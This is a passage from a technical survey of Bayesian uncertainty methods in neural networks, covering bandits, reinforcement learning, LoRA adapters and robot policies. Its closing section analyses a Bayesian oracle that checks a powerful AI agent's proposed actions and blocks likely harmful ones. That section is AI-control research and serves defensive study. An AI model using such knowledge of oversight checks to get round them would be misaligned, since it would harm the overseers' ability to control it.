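Bandit problems have the same structure on a larger scale. An agent repeatedly chooses among many actions with unknown average rewards, and its regret is the reward it loses by not always taking the best action. Thompson sampling, a standard strategy, draws one setting of the weights from the posterior, takes the action that is best under that setting, and updates the posterior with the result. Because one draw determines the predicted rewards of all actions, trying one action can also change the agent's estimates for others that share its features. This works only if the posterior has the right correlations between predictions.

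Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek tested many approximate posteriors with Thompson sampling in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (2018). Many methods that had succeeded in supervised learning did poorly, partly because their uncertainty estimates converged too slowly for an agent that has to act after every few observations. They got more robust results from a simple combination, using an ordinary network to learn features and exact Bayesian linear regression on those features to estimate uncertainty.

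The Neural Testbed measured joint predictions directly. It generates two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs from random ReLU networks, so the true probabilities are known. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 examples, and the score is the KL divergence from the truth for one label and for ten labels together. Lower is better:

| Method | Accuracy | One label | Ten labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
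| Single network | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| SGLD | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss is roughly ten times its loss on one label. The deep ensemble, dropout and Bayes by Backprop barely differ from it, which means that the disagreement they compute carries almost no information about which outcomes go together. A test of single predictions would have rated all seven methods about equal. (A hypermodel is a network that turns random numbers into weights for another network.)

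Osband and colleagues proposed prior functions, a small change to an ensemble, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each member's prediction is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random network. The trained network learns to cancel the random one only near the data, so the members disagree elsewhere.

The regression with two weights shows why this helps. An ordinary ensemble with weight decay had zero variance at both inputs. Giving each member a fixed pair of weights drawn at random from the prior raises the variance at (1, −1) to 2, the exact value. If each member also trains on outcomes with freshly added noise, the variance at (1, 1) matches its exact value too, 0.095. In this linear case, an ensemble with both changes samples from the true posterior.

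Osband and colleagues tested whether joint predictions matter for decisions by running Thompson sampling on bandits with 1,000 actions in 50 dimensions. After 50,000 steps, total regret correlated strongly with the ten-label score but not significantly with the one-label score. The result held across seven activation functions and a range of network widths. They left out SGLD, the best predictor, because it would have needed several orders of magnitude more computation than is practical for an online agent.

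The evidence comes from small synthetic problems and a handful of methods. The tested networks had much the same architecture as the ones that generated the data, so the failures are more telling because the model class was nearly right. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) later reported the same strong link between joint predictions and performance in decision problems. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) offers a less demanding way to produce joint predictions, in which a small extra network uses the features of an ordinary one and adds an output that varies with a random input. On the Neural Testbed, this method improved joint predictions with less computation than an ensemble with prior functions.

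In Bayesian optimisation, an algorithm searches for the best settings for an expensive process, such as a chemical synthesis, and uses a model's uncertainty to choose the next trial. The model is usually a Gaussian process. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared Gaussian processes with several kinds of Bayesian network and found that the ranking depended heavily on the problem. HMC was the most successful inference method for networks with a distribution over all their weights, while deep ensembles did relatively poorly. Infinitely wide networks, whose posterior can be computed exactly, looked especially promising when there were many variables to set. Accurate inference seems to improve results in Bayesian optimisation, unlike on many benchmarks with fixed data sets.

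Some researchers now drop the distribution over weights. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* trains a network to predict the next observation, updates it with each new outcome, and samples from that prediction to make decisions.

### Colder agents in deep Q-learning

Reinforcement learning adds a complication, because an agent's actions affect later situations as well as the immediate reward. In Q-learning, a network estimates the value of each action, which is the total future reward it leads to. The network isn't given the correct values, so it learns from the temporal difference error, which is the difference between its estimate and the sum of the reward it received and its estimate for the next situation. Bayesian versions usually assume these errors are Gaussian and put a Gaussian prior on the weights.

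*Priors Matter* ran Bayesian Q-learning on simplified Atari games at five posterior temperatures from 0 to 1, with 50 random seeds. Lower temperatures clearly went with higher scores, even on the game used to tune the settings at $T = 1$. This is surprising because a colder posterior underestimates uncertainty and so discourages exploration. On Deep Sea, a task built to require exploration, an ensemble of MAP solutions did better than samples from the posterior.

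The experiments used no data augmentation, so it cannot be the cause. The assumed likelihood is a more plausible one. In a deterministic game with a deterministic optimal policy, the temporal difference errors are also deterministic, so a Gaussian with a fixed spread models noise that is not there. In tests, neither a Gaussian nor a logistic distribution fitted the errors of trained agents. The distribution of errors also changed during training, so a likelihood that fitted at one stage would be wrong at another.

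The prior also looked wrong. The hidden-layer weights of agents trained in 18 environments had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were much closer to a Laplace distribution (unrelated to the Laplace approximation). Using that distribution as the prior improved performance, and a prior learned from other tasks improved it further. Both findings suggest that premise 2 limits these agents, but they do not rule out premise 1 as a limit too, because nobody has a near-exact posterior for such an agent to compare with.

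### Posteriors over adapters

A distribution over all the weights of a large language model is rarely practical. Most Bayesian work on these models therefore concerns adapters, above all low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows. Together they have 65,536 trainable weights, 0.4% as many as $W_0$, which is few enough for the methods used on smaller networks.

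*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which fits a Laplace approximation to the adapter's weights after ordinary fine-tuning. It made fine-tuned models considerably less overconfident. BLoB (2024) uses variational inference during fine-tuning, learning a mean and variance for each weight in the adapter matrix $A$ and a single value for each weight in $B$. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, which trains adapters with IVON, reported better accuracy and calibration than both on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. IVON raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and lowered calibration error by 5.4 compared with ordinary AdamW fine-tuning.

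Fine-tuning on a small data set tends to make a language model overconfident, so these gains address a real problem. But on familiar questions, a much simpler way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the logits by one number, tuned on held-out questions. If a model is 95% confident on two-choice questions and gets 80% right, dividing by 2.1 lowers its confidence to 80%. This requires no posterior, so lower calibration error is weak evidence that an adapter's disagreement reflects ignorance.

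The more basic limitation is that the posterior treats $W_0$ as known. Suppose pretraining has fixed both weights in the two-weight regression, and the adapter adds the same number $a$ to each. The prediction at (1, 1) changes by $2a$, but the prediction at (1, −1) never changes, so its epistemic variance is zero with or without fine-tuning data, even if the pretrained difference between the weights is badly wrong. In a language model, $W_0$ contains nearly everything the model learned about the world. A posterior over the adapter can represent uncertainty about how to adapt that knowledge, but not about whether the knowledge is correct. Perhaps for a related reason, Rosso and colleagues found that adapter uncertainty stayed flat as the fine-tuning data grew.

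Ensembles of adapters have the same limitation. Every member shares $W_0$, and because $B$ normally starts at zero, they all begin as the same function. Random initialization does much less to make the members differ than it does in an image ensemble, which may partly explain why ensembles have done poorly on fine-tuned language models.

### Robots and deployed systems

A robot that recognises an unfamiliar situation could ask for help or for a new demonstration. The established way to estimate its uncertainty is to train several policies and measure how much their intended movements differ. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single policy can estimate uncertainty as well. It uses SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, on ten simulated household tasks.

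Their method stores the internal features that the policy computes for its training demonstrations, puts a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel on those features, and uses the posterior variance as the uncertainty estimate. Fitting the Gaussian process requires no outcomes or further training, and it leaves the policy unchanged.

The scores were about as good as disagreement between two policies at ranking tasks by failure rate, selecting new demonstrations, and choosing which situations to hand to a stronger policy that stood in for a human expert. They were up to 50 times faster to compute and up to 44 times faster to set up after each round of fine-tuning.

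Keller and colleagues also found that a score's performance on these tests depends mostly on how well it identifies tasks with few demonstrations. Within a task, the robot's success varies so much between attempts that the tests can hardly distinguish a good ranking of situations from a poor one. The researchers therefore altered the camera images, the instructions and the robot's reported state in controlled ways. Their scores detected most of these changes at least as well as the ensembles did. One of their scores was also better at choosing which situations within a task to hand over to the stronger policy, when that policy had trained on the same kinds of change.

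The ensemble had only two members, so a larger one might have closed the gap. The result still matters for the value of weight distributions, because the method gave a useful warning without one, using only distance from the demonstrations. Like the Mahalanobis detector, it gives no warning if an unfamiliar scene has the same features as a familiar one. It may also give a warning when none is needed, since a policy may work well in an unfamiliar scene.

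These experiments took place in simulation, and few published accounts describe Bayesian neural networks used in industry. Wenzel and colleagues knew of none in early 2020, though at least one partial exception already existed. *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (Zhu and Laptev, 2017) describes using Monte Carlo dropout to forecast trip numbers, and using the forecasts to detect anomalies in the company's metrics. The prediction intervals combined the spread from dropout with a noise level estimated on held-out data, so their coverage does not show that the dropout part was right on its own.

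### A cautious Bayesian predictor

The most ambitious proposed use of Bayesian uncertainty is to stop a powerful AI system from doing harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a separate predictor that checks each action the system proposes. The predictor keeps a posterior over theories of how the world works. It looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, and blocks the action if harm is too likely under that theory, rather than averaging the predictions of all the theories.

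Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory. If the data come from $\tau^*$, its posterior probability can fall for a while through bad luck, but it is unlikely to fall far. The expected value of $1/p(\tau^* \mid D)$ never rises as data arrive, and it follows that the posterior probability of $\tau^*$ stays above $\delta$ times its prior probability forever, except with probability at most $\delta$. On that condition,

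$$p(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \;\le\; \frac{\max_\tau\; p(\tau \mid D)\; p(\text{harm} \mid \tau)}{\delta\; p(\tau^*)}.$$

The numerator can in principle be computed without knowing which theory is true. The bound also holds when observations depend on one another, as they do when an agent's actions influence what happens next.

The bound is weak when its denominator is small. Suppose the true theory had a prior probability of 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05. To guarantee that the chance of harm is at most 1%, the numerator must be no larger than 0.00005, so any theory that predicts certain harm and has a posterior probability above 1 in 20,000 is enough to block the action. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million, a theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 2 billion would block it, and a predictor this cautious might allow almost no actions.

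With independent observations and enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. The theory that maximises the numerator must then predict at least as much harm as the true theory does, so the predictor can use its estimate without the denominator. But the posterior alone doesn't show when this point has been reached.

Both results require the true theory to have nonzero prior probability. Otherwise, the denominator is zero, the bound is uninformative, and the posterior can concentrate on a wrong theory that predicts no harm. A theory about which actions are dangerous is also much harder to include in the prior than a curve through data points.

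Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger design in 2025 called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain observations, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. The system has no goals of its own, and one of its intended uses is as a guardrail of the kind described above. Building it would require a good approximation to a posterior over very rich theories. The approximation would have to be accurate for improbable theories that predict disaster, because the bound depends on them, whereas a model average depends mainly on the most probable theories. A hundred exact samples from the posterior would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of including a theory with a probability of 1 in 20,000, so a guardrail would have to search for such theories deliberately.
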